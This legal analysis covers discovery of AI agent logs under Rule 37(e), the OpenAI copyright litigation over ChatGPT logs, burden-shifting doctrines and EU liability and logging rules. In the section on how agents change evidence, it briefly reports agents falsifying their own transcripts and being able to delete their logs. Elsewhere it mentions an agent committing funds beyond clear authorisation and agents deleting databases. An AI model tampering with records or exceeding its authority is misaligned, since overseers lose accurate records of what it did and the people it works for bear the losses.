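Rule 37(e) governs what a federal court can do when a party loses electronic records. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains that the rule relies on the judge-made duty to preserve records and doesn't create its own. To apply the rule, a judge has to answer up to five questions.

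| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the party have a duty to keep the record when it was lost? | Go to question 2 | No sanction |
| 2. Did the party take reasonable steps to keep it? | No sanction | Go to question 3 |
| 3. Can further discovery restore or replace it? | No sanction | Go to questions 4 and 5 |
| 4. Did the loss prejudice the other side? | Measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice" | No sanction, unless the answer to question 5 is yes |
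| 5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the record? | The judge may order an adverse inference, dismiss the party's claims or enter judgment against it | Nothing beyond the measures in question 4 |

The curative measures in question 4 can still weaken the retailer's case. A judge might let the customer tell the jury that the retailer lost the log, or bar the retailer from using related evidence. But the judge can't tell the jury to assume that the log would have helped the customer without finding that the retailer intended to deprive the customer of it. A retailer that simply forgot to change a setting had no such intent.

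*Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, recounts that several federal appeals courts had allowed an adverse inference against parties that lost evidence through negligence. The current version of Rule 37(e) ended that for electronic records in December 2015 but did not change the law on physical evidence. If an AI agent controls a warehouse robot that injures someone, and the owner then scraps the robot, the older law applies to the robot and Rule 37(e) applies to its logs.

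A separate provision, Rule 37(b), applies when a party disobeys a court order to keep or produce records, and it allows serious sanctions without requiring intent. An operator therefore faces more risk once a judge has issued a specific order.

### *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT, and other publishers and authors brought similar suits. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which are stored conversations with users, to see how often it reproduced their articles. The same discovery rules would govern an operator's agent logs, although OpenAI is a developer and these are chat logs.

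In a January 2024 letter, the *Times* told OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's outputs. OpenAI continued to delete some conversations, including those users had asked it to delete. A year later Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises discovery in their lawsuit, declined to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could separate the deleted chats or make them anonymous. By May OpenAI still had not said whether it would do so without an order. On May 13, 2025, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed it to "preserve and segregate" all output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

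OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused three days later in a second *Order* (Wang, 2025). She assured the company that the first order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein kept the first order in force in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) quotes him as calling it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

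An operator can't assume that a routine deletion schedule or a privacy law will excuse it from keeping relevant logs. A retailer that can pause deletion for only the affected customers is in a better position to resist an order to preserve every customer's logs.

In September 2025 the *Times* had to defend its own handling of logs. Its staff use an internal tool called ChatExplorer that runs on OpenAI's models, and the defendants, OpenAI and Microsoft, asked for all of the tool's logs. The *Times* had lost some of them. Kilpatrick explains that the *Times*'s lawyers had ordered a legal hold, but the employee responsible thought the logs were kept for one year when they were in storage that kept them for 90 days. After discovering the mistake, the *Times* moved the logs to storage that keeps them for 360 days and started a second copy that is kept for ten years.

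Wang refused the request. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times' AI Tool Logs* (2025) reports that she found the logs neither relevant nor proportional, because the defendants had misunderstood which "use" matters in a fair-use defence. Because the logs were irrelevant, losing them did not trigger Rule 37(e). This ruling is the closest to an ordinary business's position, and it should reassure companies that a lawsuit doesn't open every record of their AI use. It offers little reassurance to an operator whose agent caused the plaintiff's loss, since that agent's log is obviously relevant. In such a case, the same 90-day mistake could have led to sanctions.

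Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, lawyers at Duane Morris, report in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that on October 9, 2025, Wang approved an agreement ending the broad preservation duty as of September 26. By that date, OpenAI had spent more than four months under an order to keep data it had promised some users it would delete. It still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to go on preserving data from certain listed accounts. The lawyers advise companies to track how much data they are holding and what it costs, so that they can negotiate a similar end to a preservation order.

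The next dispute was over which logs OpenAI had to give the publishers. They had asked for a sample of 120 million conversations and accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million. OpenAI then wanted to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. On November 7, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and on December 2 refused to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI had not shown how the disclosure would endanger users' privacy, given that OpenAI would remove identifying details and a protective order restricted the publishers' use of the logs.

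Stein upheld the decision on January 5, 2026, and the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* notes that he also rejected OpenAI's proposal to search the logs first. Wang had reasoned that even conversations without the publishers' content could bear on OpenAI's fair-use defence, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). By the same reasoning, if an operator argued that its agent almost never makes mistakes, the plaintiff could ask for a sample of ordinary runs to check that claim.

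OpenAI produced the sample in mid-December with 19 billion redactions, around a thousand per conversation. Wang called it "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. Operators could use automatic redaction to protect customers' data in agent logs, but it has to leave enough text for the other side to follow what happened.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that she postponed ruling on a request for sanctions. The publishers presumably wanted the older logs because they are more likely to contain protected text. An operator that fixes its agent after an incident should likewise expect plaintiffs to ask for the logs from before the fix, which its deletion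 schedule will remove first.

### The 2026 sanctions motion

The publishers filed a much larger sanctions motion on July 9, 2026. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of ChatGPT conversations after the *Times* sued and made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them. They also say it kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order. By their account, OpenAI had to replace more than a million of the 20 million sampled conversations because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error.

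Their other main complaint is that OpenAI repeatedly told the court it had no practical way to search its logs for the publishers' articles. According to the motion, a company witness admitted in April 2026 that OpenAI already had tools to do this, and the company also had a set of 78 million conversations from which it had removed identifying details.

The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, treat it as established that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying of their work, tell the jury so, and award them legal costs. OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and find an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a timeline that runs to October 30,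 2026, lists no ruling on the sanctions motion.

OpenAI plainly had a duty to preserve relevant evidence by the time the *Times* sued, so the dispute is mostly over the remaining questions under Rule 37(e). OpenAI can argue that keeping every conversation would have been unreasonable, especially after Wang declined to order it in January 2025, and that the surviving logs are an adequate replacement. The publishers can reply that the deleted chats differed from the surviving ones, because people using ChatGPT to get around a paywall had a reason to delete theirs. To get the harshest sanctions under Rule 37(e), the publishers must prove that OpenAI intended to deprive them of the evidence. They also rely on Rule 37(b), where the deletions after May 2025 matter most.

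The allegation about searching is probably the most useful part of the motion for operators. A company that monitors its agents has software that searches their transcripts for problems, so it will have difficulty convincing a judge that it can't search them for a plaintiff's name. Monitoring therefore weakens a common objection to discovery, that finding the relevant records would cost too much.

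### What agents change

Agent logs can be deleted before the duty to preserve them begins. Railway's cheapest plans keep audit logs for 48 hours. If PocketOS was on one of those plans, the entry for the Friday deletion would have expired on Sunday, the day PocketOS got its data back. The blog Subject to Inquiry notes that OpenAI's services delete some data within 30 days and calls the resulting window for a litigation hold "dangerously narrow".

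The copies also expire at different times. A company's email is usually on one system, where one administrator can stop the deletion. But an agent run's records are often spread over several companies, so an operator that saves most of them may still lose the one that matters. Scattered copies sometimes help, though, because one vendor's record can replace one that another lost. For example, Railway's records might show the command an agent sent even if the laptop's transcript was gone.

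An operator can't replace a lost log by rerunning the agent, because the agent's behaviour varies between runs. Text can also be lost in long sessions, because some agent software condenses older messages into a summary. If the operator had saved the full text, discarding it later would be an ordinary loss of evidence. But if the text existed only in the model's working input, a judge might decide that it was never a stored record.

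Agents can also damage the evidence themselves. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts. A coding agent with permission to edit files can often edit or delete its own transcripts, and it might do so only to free up disk space.

Suppose an agent deletes its logs after the operator has received a demand letter. The operator probably failed to take reasonable steps if it knew that the agent could reach the logs and left the access in place. An adverse inference under Rule 37(e) also requires that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, and it's unclear whether a company "intends" what its agent does, even if the agent's reasoning mentions hiding a mistake. Judges will probably look for a person who knew about the deletion and let it happen. If they require one, the usual result would be curative measures rather than an adverse inference. An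 operator can avoid this dispute by sending its logs to storage that the agent can't change.

### A 200-day example

A retailer's agent sends a supplier's payment to the wrong account on day 0, and the supplier loses $150,000. The retailer's system deletes each log after 30 days. On day 20, the supplier sends a letter that blames the agent and demands the money. Nobody at the retailer changes the deletion setting, so the system deletes the day 0 log on day 30. The supplier sues in federal court on day 200.

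The duty to preserve began on day 20 at the latest, because the letter made a lawsuit reasonably likely. The retailer then had ten days to save the log, and changing a setting would probably have taken little effort. It therefore fails the second question in Rule 37(e), whether it took reasonable steps to preserve the log. The date of the lawsuit hardly matters, because a hold issued on day 200 would come 170 days after the log was lost.

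The judge would next ask whether other evidence could replace the log. The bank's records can show where the money went, but not why the agent chose that account. If the supplier's case depends on whether the agent ignored a warning about the account, the log may have been the only evidence of that, and its loss has prejudiced the supplier. The judge could let the supplier tell the jury about the deleted log, and could bar the retailer from claiming that the agent saw no warning.

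If a manager had read the letter, checked the deletion date and decided to let the log be deleted, the judge could find intent. The judge might then tell the jury to assume the log was unfavorable to the retailer, or rule against the retailer without a trial. Without evidence of intent, the supplier would probably get only the curative measures.

The supplier might also argue that the duty to preserve logs began on day 0, since a missing $150,000 payment was likely to cause a dispute. That earlier date would matter for the logs of days −30 to −10, which the system deleted between day 0 and day 20. Those logs might have shown the agent making the same mistake earlier, and could be the supplier's best evidence that the retailer should have known about the risk. The earlier date wouldn't affect the day 0 log, which survived until day 30 either way.

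A different retention period could change the result, even if the retailer was just as careless.

| Retention period | When the day 0 log disappears | Position when the letter arrives on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | Day 2 | Already gone; no sanction unless the incident itself started the duty |
| 30 days | Day 30 | Ten days left to save it |
| 90 days | Day 90 | 70 days left to save it |
| 18 months | About day 550 | Still there when the supplier sues, even if nobody acts |

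The shortest retention period is the safest under Rule 37(e). But if the agent had behaved sensibly and someone at the supplier had given it the wrong account number, the 48-hour setting would have deleted the retailer's best evidence.

### Whether discovery creates a duty to log

Discovery rules don't require companies to log their AI systems, though lawyers sometimes give discovery as a reason to do so. Rule 34 covers stored information, and Rule 37(e) covers stored information that has been lost. If the retailer had never turned logging on, it could truthfully respond to the supplier's request that it had no transcript, and Rule 37(e) would not apply. The supplier could still question the retailer's employees under oath. It could also use the missing log in other ways, but those depend on the rules about burdens of proof, not on discovery.

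*Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007) is the best authority for the opposite view. Film studios sued TorrentSpy, a website that helped people find pirated films, and asked for records of what its users had requested. TorrentSpy had left its server's logging function off, so the data passed through the computer's temporary memory and disappeared within hours. A federal magistrate judge in California held that the data counted as stored information while it was in memory and ordered TorrentSpy to start preserving it, which in practice required TorrentSpy to keep logs.

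An agent's prompts and tool results also pass through an operator's memory, so a plaintiff could ask for the same kind of order. But the order in *Bunnell* applied to one defendant, after the lawsuit had begun, and the judge issued it because the data was central to the case and fairly easy to keep. The judge did not punish TorrentSpy for failing to log earlier. A similar order would be useful against an operator whose agent was still causing harm, but it couldn't recover the transcript of the run that started the dispute.

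Discovery comes closer to creating a general duty for businesses that are always in litigation. A large bank or insurer may have so many live disputes about its agents that it can rarely be sure a log is irrelevant to all of them, so it may decide that deleting any logs is too risky. Even then, discovery only obliges it to keep the logs it makes. A small operator that has never received a demand letter can generally delete its logs on schedule.

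Discovery gives operators an incentive to log, since a good record can end a case early. But the incentive is weaker for operators that suspect their agents' logs would mostly help the other side.

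## When no record exists: presumptions, burdens of proof and logging laws

Rule 37(e) does not apply to a log that never existed, and the plaintiff normally has the burden of proof. If neither side can show what the agent did, a customer who sues the operator loses, unless another rule counts the missing record against the operator.

Courts can do that in several ways, which differ in strength. An inference is a conclusion that jurors may draw but don't have to. A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion they must draw unless the operator produces evidence against it. If the court shifts the burden of proof, the operator must persuade the jury and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

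### Res ipsa loquitur

A plaintiff who relies on res ipsa loquitur generally has to show that an accident like the falling barrel doesn't normally happen without carelessness, and that the defendant controlled whatever caused it. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report for the European Commission by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, gives the example of a patient with a surgical instrument in her body after an operation. Nobody needs a record of the operation to conclude that the hospital was careless. In most states, jurors may draw that inference but don't have to. California treats the doctrine as a presumption, so the hospital would have to offer some evidence of its own.

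It is harder to infer carelessness from an agent's mistake than from a surgical instrument left inside a patient. Everyone knows that surgeons should remove their instruments, but few people know how often a carefully supervised agent deletes the wrong files. Control of the agent is also split between companies. Suppose that, out of 100 such deletions, the operator's carelessness caused 45, the developer's caused 30, and the other 25 happened without anyone being careless. Someone was careless in 75 cases, but the operator was careless in fewer than half of the 100, so the deletion alone wouldn't justify blaming the operator.

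Courts sometimes relax the control requirement. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not tell which of the doctors and nurses was responsible. California's Supreme Court let him call on all of them to explain, because he had been unconscious in their care. A customer whose files disappear while an agent is working on them knows about as little as he did. But many courts have refused to extend *Ybarra* much beyond unconscious patients. An operator with no log may also truthfully answer that it doesn't know what happened either.

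For now, the doctrine is weak against most operators. It should work better against an operator that built its own agent and ran it on its own machines, since there is nobody else to blame. It may also become stronger as courts learn which agent accidents careful operators avoid.

### Laws that require a record

Plaintiffs do much better when a law required the missing record. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), workers sued for unpaid wages, but their employer had not kept accurate records of their hours, as federal law required. The US Supreme Court held that the workers had to prove they had done unpaid work, but could estimate how much by reasonable inference. The employer then had to prove the estimate wrong. If it couldn't, a court could award wages based on the estimate, because the employer had caused the uncertainty by breaking the law.

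Some state courts have done the same for medical records. In *Public Health Trust v. Valcin* (1987), a Florida hospital could not produce the surgeon's notes of an operation. The state's Supreme Court held that if the missing notes hindered the patient in proving her case, the hospital had to prove that the surgeon had not been negligent. Alaska's Supreme Court followed a similar approach in *Sweet v. Sisters of Providence* (1994). *Liability Under Uncertainty* (Porat and Stein, 1999) cites *Sweet* as a case in which a merely negligent breach of the duty to keep records shifted the burden of proof. German law similarly presumes that a doctor did not take an important step in the treatment if it is missing from the patient's file.

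If that German rule applied to agents, an operator with no record of approving a payment would have to prove that someone approved it. But all of these rules depend on an existing legal duty to keep the record, and few American laws impose one on an ordinary business running an agent. A hospital whose agent updates patients' charts has such a duty, as does a stockbroker whose agent places trades. A retailer with a refund agent generally has to keep accounts of its payments but doesn't have to keep the agent's prompts or tool calls.

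### Negligence per se

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a defendant that breaks a safety law may be negligent for that reason alone, and the plaintiff does not have to prove what a reasonable person would have done. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy at night without the lights that a statute required was "negligence in itself". The other side still had to show that the missing lights contributed to the collision. Courts also generally require that the law was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred. In some states, including California, a violation creates only a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut.

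A logging law fits this doctrine badly because a missing log, unlike missing lights on a buggy, doesn't cause the accident. A law requiring operators to monitor their agents would fit much better. American plaintiffs have few such laws to cite, and legislators can write a statute so that private plaintiffs can't use it.

### Evidential damage

Courts have long penalized people for destroying or withholding evidence. In *Armory v. Delamirie*, an English case from 1722, a goldsmith took a jewel and refused to produce it, so the judge told the jury to assume it was as valuable as possible. Porat and Stein argue that the law should go further and treat "evidential damage" as a harm in itself. On their theory, anyone who negligently makes a case harder to prove should either compensate the person affected or bear the burden of proof at trial.

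They justify liability for lost evidence on grounds of fairness and efficiency. A victim who loses evidence she was entitled to also loses some control over her legal rights, and her claim is worth less in a settlement. Liability would also give people a reason to preserve evidence when doing so costs less than losing it. They criticise existing law for concentrating on physical destruction, because a person can make a fact impossible to prove without destroying anything. Even when evidence is destroyed, the victim can usually sue only if the destruction was intentional.

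They set compensation by comparing what the claim would have settled for with and without the evidence. The operator in the earlier Hand test example had four harmful runs a year, each costing a customer $150,000, and could keep a log for $20,000 a year. If the log would raise the average customer's chance of winning from 30% to 50%, each claim would be worth $75,000 instead of $45,000, so the missing log would cost the four customers $120,000 in total. The Hand test alone did not require this log, but the operator has to keep it if evidential damage counts as harm.

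Most of the $120,000 is money that the operator saves, so society as a whole hasn't lost that amount. Better evidence makes operators who deserve to pay more likely to do so, but Porat and Stein's efficiency argument works only if this also makes operators more careful.

Their theory is also easier to apply when someone destroyed a record than when nobody made one. The customer can complain about losing information only if she was entitled to it, and it's unclear what entitles her to a transcript of an agent's work. The best answer is probably that the operator chose to use a system whose actions only a log can reconstruct. Stein (2014) applied the theory to a Florida malpractice case in which no document had been destroyed. A neurologist's patient had become quadriplegic and died. Stein argued that the neurologist had left the patient unable to prove the cause, and should therefore have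 to produce convincing evidence that he was not responsible.

American courts have not adopted the general theory. In *Cedars-Sinai v. Superior Court* (1998), a case about missing hospital records, California's Supreme Court refused to let people sue an opponent even for deliberately destroying evidence. The court thought existing penalties were enough and a new kind of claim would lead to endless litigation. Shifting the burden of proof avoids further lawsuits because it happens inside the original one.

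### Logging by design

In 2019 the European Commission's expert group proposed a similar idea for AI, called "logging by design". Producers would have to build logging into a product if the records were typically essential for finding out whether one of its risks had caused an accident. If the log was missing, or the victim couldn't get reasonable access to it, the court would presume whatever the log should have helped to prove.

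The group's main example is a crash between two self-driving cars that normally signal each other to decide which should enter a lane first. The owner of one car refuses to disclose the car's data. The court then presumes that her car signaled the other to go first and went anyway. If her car had never recorded the data, she would still have to pay the victim, but could recover the money from the car's producer. This matters for AI agents because an operator often can't log what the developer's product doesn't expose.

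Courts would limit the proposed logging duty according to the cost of logging, the size of the risk, other ways of getting the information and the effect on people's rights. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies thought self-driving cars should keep logs but a talking doll should not, because recording a child's conversations would do more harm than good. It also thought operators should have a separate duty to monitor the systems they use.

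The Commission used parts of this in the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in September 2022. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and would have presumed a breach of duty if a company disobeyed. In some cases, they would also have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The proposal expressly covered businesses that used a high-risk system and failed to monitor it as its instructions required. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Negligence claims against European operators therefore still depend on each country's own law.

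### The Product Liability Directive

The EU did pass new rules on defective products in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Member states have until December 9 of that year to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

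The directive expressly treats software as a product, so an AI agent can be one. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. The manufacturer is usually liable. Manufacturers include companies that develop a product for their own use or sell someone else's under their own name. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the product's importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

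A business that merely uses an agent it has bought is not a manufacturer, but it becomes one if it substantially modifies the agent outside the developer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Where safety law doesn't define a substantial modification, a change counts only if it alters the agent's performance, purpose or type in a way the developer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. Telling a customer-service agent about a retailer's refund policy is probably not a substantial modification, but connecting the same agent to a machine that dispenses medicine may be.

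The directive also leaves out most of the losses that office agents cause. Only individuals can claim. They can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. But the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial loss. PocketOS's customers could not have used it, because they were businesses that lost business data.

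Under Article 9, a qualifying claimant who shows that the claim is plausible can have the court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would be useful with thousands of pages of agent transcripts. Most European countries have nothing like American discovery, so this is a bigger change there than it would be in the United States.

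Article 10 then lets the claimant rely on several presumptions, all of which the manufacturer can rebut.

| What has happened | What the court presumes | Use when no log exists |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | Probably none, since it had no log to disclose |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect | Strong, if the law required logging |
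| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use | A defect | Good, if other evidence shows the malfunction |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | That the defect caused the damage | Good, once the claimant has established the defect |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Good, if the missing log is part of the difficulty |

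The presumption about broken safety rules comes closest to requiring logging by design. According to the directive's preamble, this presumption applies when a product lacks the means to log its operation required by EU or national law. A developer that left out a compulsory logging function would therefore start the case with its agent presumed defective. But no law requires such a function for most agents.

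A claimant may also be able to rely on how often other people's agents have failed. According to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2015 case against Boston Scientific that a pacemaker could be defective because its product group failed far more often than normal, even without proof that the individual device was faulty. If one version of an agent has an abnormally high rate of deleting files, a claimant could make the same argument without a log of her own run. But a court might be less willing to accept that argument for lost holiday photographs than for a device that keeps someone alive.

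### The AI Act's logging and monitoring duties

The EU's AI Act applies to operators more directly, but only if their systems are "high-risk". These include many systems used for hiring, credit scoring or grading exams, and AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding or refund agent usually won't be high-risk.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks, follow the system's performance after sale and monitor its operation. Article 19 requires the developer to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of the operator, unless other law sets a different period.

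Article 26 also requires the operator to monitor the system as its instructions direct and to assign competent people with enough authority to oversee it. An operator that has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk must stop using it and tell the developer or distributor and the authorities (European Commission, *Article 26*). An operator that stores logs but never reads them might satisfy the storage rule but would still be breaking the monitoring rule.

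These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that buys a hiring agent in 2027 and leaves its design alone might never have to keep logs under the Act.

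Even a compliant log might not resolve a lawsuit. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are inadequate for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from confusion over delegation and oversight. A hiring agent's log might show that the agent rejected an applicant, but not whether the manager read anything before approving the rejection.

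The AI Act relies mainly on regulators, who can impose fines, for enforcement and doesn't give victims a general right to damages. Victims may still be able to use a breach of the Act in a lawsuit under national law. German law, for example, allows damages for violating a statute meant to protect the victim, but courts have yet to decide whether this rule covers the Act's logging and monitoring duties.

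### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a way for American courts to reach operators without waiting for a logging statute. It discusses a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He had plainly authorised the agent to contact people, but whether he had authorised it to commit that much money depends on his instructions, the agent's permissions and whether it asked him to confirm, all of which a log would show.

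Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard requires an agent to ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, disclose uncertainty, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goals, and leave a reliable log. The developer or operator that controls the recording must preserve the prompts, tool calls, approvals, permissions and system state in a form that makes tampering detectable. If the log is missing or selective, a court could treat this as evidence of defective design, draw an adverse inference, or shift the burden of proof to the party that controlled the logging.

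This would remove most of the advantage of not keeping logs. Yao points out that the company most likely to face liability also controls the main evidence, so it has a reason to record too little.

It's less clear who "controlled" the logging when several companies are involved. Cursor's product did not provide an exportable record of approvals, but PocketOS could have written a hook to make one. A court could reasonably blame either. Under the expert group's solution, the operator would pay the victim and then recover the money from the producer, so the victim would not have to argue about which company was responsible. But an American operator's software licence might prevent it from recovering anything.

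Courts could also judge an operator by evidence other than a log. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests inferring human fault from an AI system's observable behaviour, and treating its safety architecture as evidence of how careful people were. If an operator can't say why its agent deleted a database, the agent's settings may still show that the operator let it delete databases without asking anyone. A court may not need a new presumption in such a case.

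### Objections to shifting the burden

A burden shift could be hard on small operators. A bank can hire people to design and secure an agent's logs, while a repair shop may not know that the logging setting exists. Basic logging is cheap, as Elastic's script showed, but keeping customers' personal data safe costs more than recording it. Courts could follow the expert group and apply the presumption only where logging was proportionate. That would protect some small operators, but the parties would argue about proportionality in every case.

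Logs can also go missing for innocent reasons, such as when a computer crashes, a supplier deletes its copy, or privacy law requires an operator to erase personal data. An operator can't rebut a presumption if the missing log was the only evidence that could do so. In *Valcin*, the patient first had to show that the gap hindered her case, which is a sensible limit. Courts should also presume only what the missing part would have shown. An operator that lost ten minutes of a transcript might have to prove what its agent did in those ten minutes, but not that it supervised the agent properly all year.

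The most basic objection to presuming carelessness is that careful operators would pay for accidents that weren't their fault. Suppose 100 operators kept no logs and their agents caused harm, and 40 of the operators were careless. If victims have to prove carelessness and can't, no operator pays, and courts get the 40 careless operators' cases wrong. If courts presume carelessness and no operator can rebut it, all 100 pay, and courts get the other 60 cases wrong, so the presumption makes things worse on these figures.

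But the presumption would give careful operators a strong reason to start logging, because a good log would free them from liability. Suppose 50 of the 60 careful operators did so, and none of the careless ones. That would leave 50 operators without logs, 40 of them careless, so courts applying the presumption would get only ten cases wrong. A burden shift is therefore much easier to defend if operators know about it in advance and can afford to start logging. Applying it to an agent that ran before anyone expected such a rule would mostly move money from operators to victims.

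### A wiped laptop in two legal systems

A freelance translator takes a slow laptop to a repair shop. The shop removes unneeded files with an AI agent it bought from a developer, and it has never turned on the agent's logging. The laptop comes back empty. She has lost ten years of family photographs and a finished translation worth $8,000, and has no other copies of either.

In an American negligence case, the customer should find it fairly easy to establish a duty, because she has a contract with the shop and left the laptop in its care. The shop might argue that lost files are a purely financial loss, or rely on a liability limit in its repair form. If those arguments fail, she still has to show that the shop was careless.

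Her best argument is that the technician should have copied the files before running an agent that could delete them, and she can make it without a log. She can ask him under oath whether he made a copy. If he didn't, a jury could easily find that negligent, and a copy would have prevented the loss whatever the agent did.

The missing log matters more if the technician insists that the laptop's drive had already failed. Res ipsa loquitur might help her because the shop had sole control of the laptop, but slow laptops sometimes have failing drives. She can also use the law of bailment, which covers goods left in someone else's care. In many states, if goods come back damaged, the court presumes that the business was careless unless the business offers another explanation. The shop would have to support its story about the drive, and a log showing whether the files were still there when the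 agent started would have settled the question. If she wins, she will probably recover the $8,000 but little for the photographs, since American courts seldom award much for sentimental value.

Now suppose the shop is in France and the developer began selling the agent there in 2027. Under the Product Liability Directive, the translator can't sue the shop, because it didn't make or modify the agent. She can sue the developer over the photographs but not for the €8,000, because the translation was professional data. For the photographs, she can recover only her material losses and whatever French law allows for distress.

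She could ask the court to make the developer disclose its evidence, but the agent ran on the shop's equipment and the developer has no record of the run. The shop isn't a defendant, so Article 9 doesn't apply to it. She would have to show by other means that the agent deleted the files, perhaps by having an expert examine the drive. The court might then presume a defect, either because wiping the whole laptop was an obvious malfunction or because a defect was likely and too difficult to prove.

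The developer's natural defence is that the technician told the agent to erase everything. The shop kept no log, so the developer would have trouble proving this and could lose money as a result. The technician's carelessness wouldn't reduce what the developer owed the claimant either, because the directive doesn't allow a reduction for a third party's conduct. A developer in that position has a good reason to turn logging on by default.

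If the shop had built the agent itself, it would be the manufacturer and would face the same presumptions, and its repair form could not limit her claim under the directive. Because the shop bought the agent, she would have to sue it for the €8,000 under ordinary French law, where the directive's presumptions would not help her. The proposed AI Liability Directive might have helped, but it has been withdrawn.

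## Class actions and shareholder suits

Many of the people an AI agent harms will lose too little to justify suing on their own. Suppose a subscription company's billing agent wrongly charges 400,000 customers $35 each. Nobody would pay a lawyer thousands of dollars to recover $35, so the company might keep most of the $14 million.

In a class action, one or a few customers sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim. If they win or settle, their lawyers usually ask the judge for a share of the money. A quarter of a $14 million recovery would be $3.5 million, enough to pay for experts and a long search through the company's logs. Because more money is at stake than in a single customer's suit, a broad request for those logs is also easier to justify as proportional.

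A defendant's position changes most when the judge certifies the class, which lets the case proceed for the whole group. In 2025 a federal judge certified a class of copyright owners whose books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites. With tens of billions of dollars at stake, Anthropic soon settled for $1.5 billion, according to *DMCAR Trend #9*, a review of class actions by the defence lawyers Maatman and Riley.

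### Rule 23

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the tests for certifying a class action. The class must be too large for everyone to sue individually, and its members must share at least one question of law or fact. The named plaintiffs' claims must be typical of the rest, and they and their lawyers must be able to represent the class adequately. Plaintiffs seeking damages for a class usually must also show that the common questions predominate over individual ones and that a class action is the best way to resolve the dispute. Members of a damages class are bound by the result unless they opt out.

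A question counts as common only if its answer settles something important for every class member at once. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women accused Walmart of discrimination in pay and promotion. The Supreme Court rejected the class because local managers had made most of the pay and promotion decisions, and nothing connected those decisions. The billing customers have an easier case for a class if one mistaken instruction caused every charge.

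Courts disagree about how easy it must be to identify class members. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia requires a reliable and practical method for identifying them, while the one in San Francisco doesn't treat this as a separate requirement. The billing company's payment records would probably satisfy either court.

Class members also need a concrete injury to recover damages in federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had marked 8,185 people's files as possible matches with a government list of terrorists and other criminals, only because their names were similar. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The Supreme Court held that those 1,853 could sue over the false matches, but the other 6,332 could not, because nobody outside the company had seen their files.

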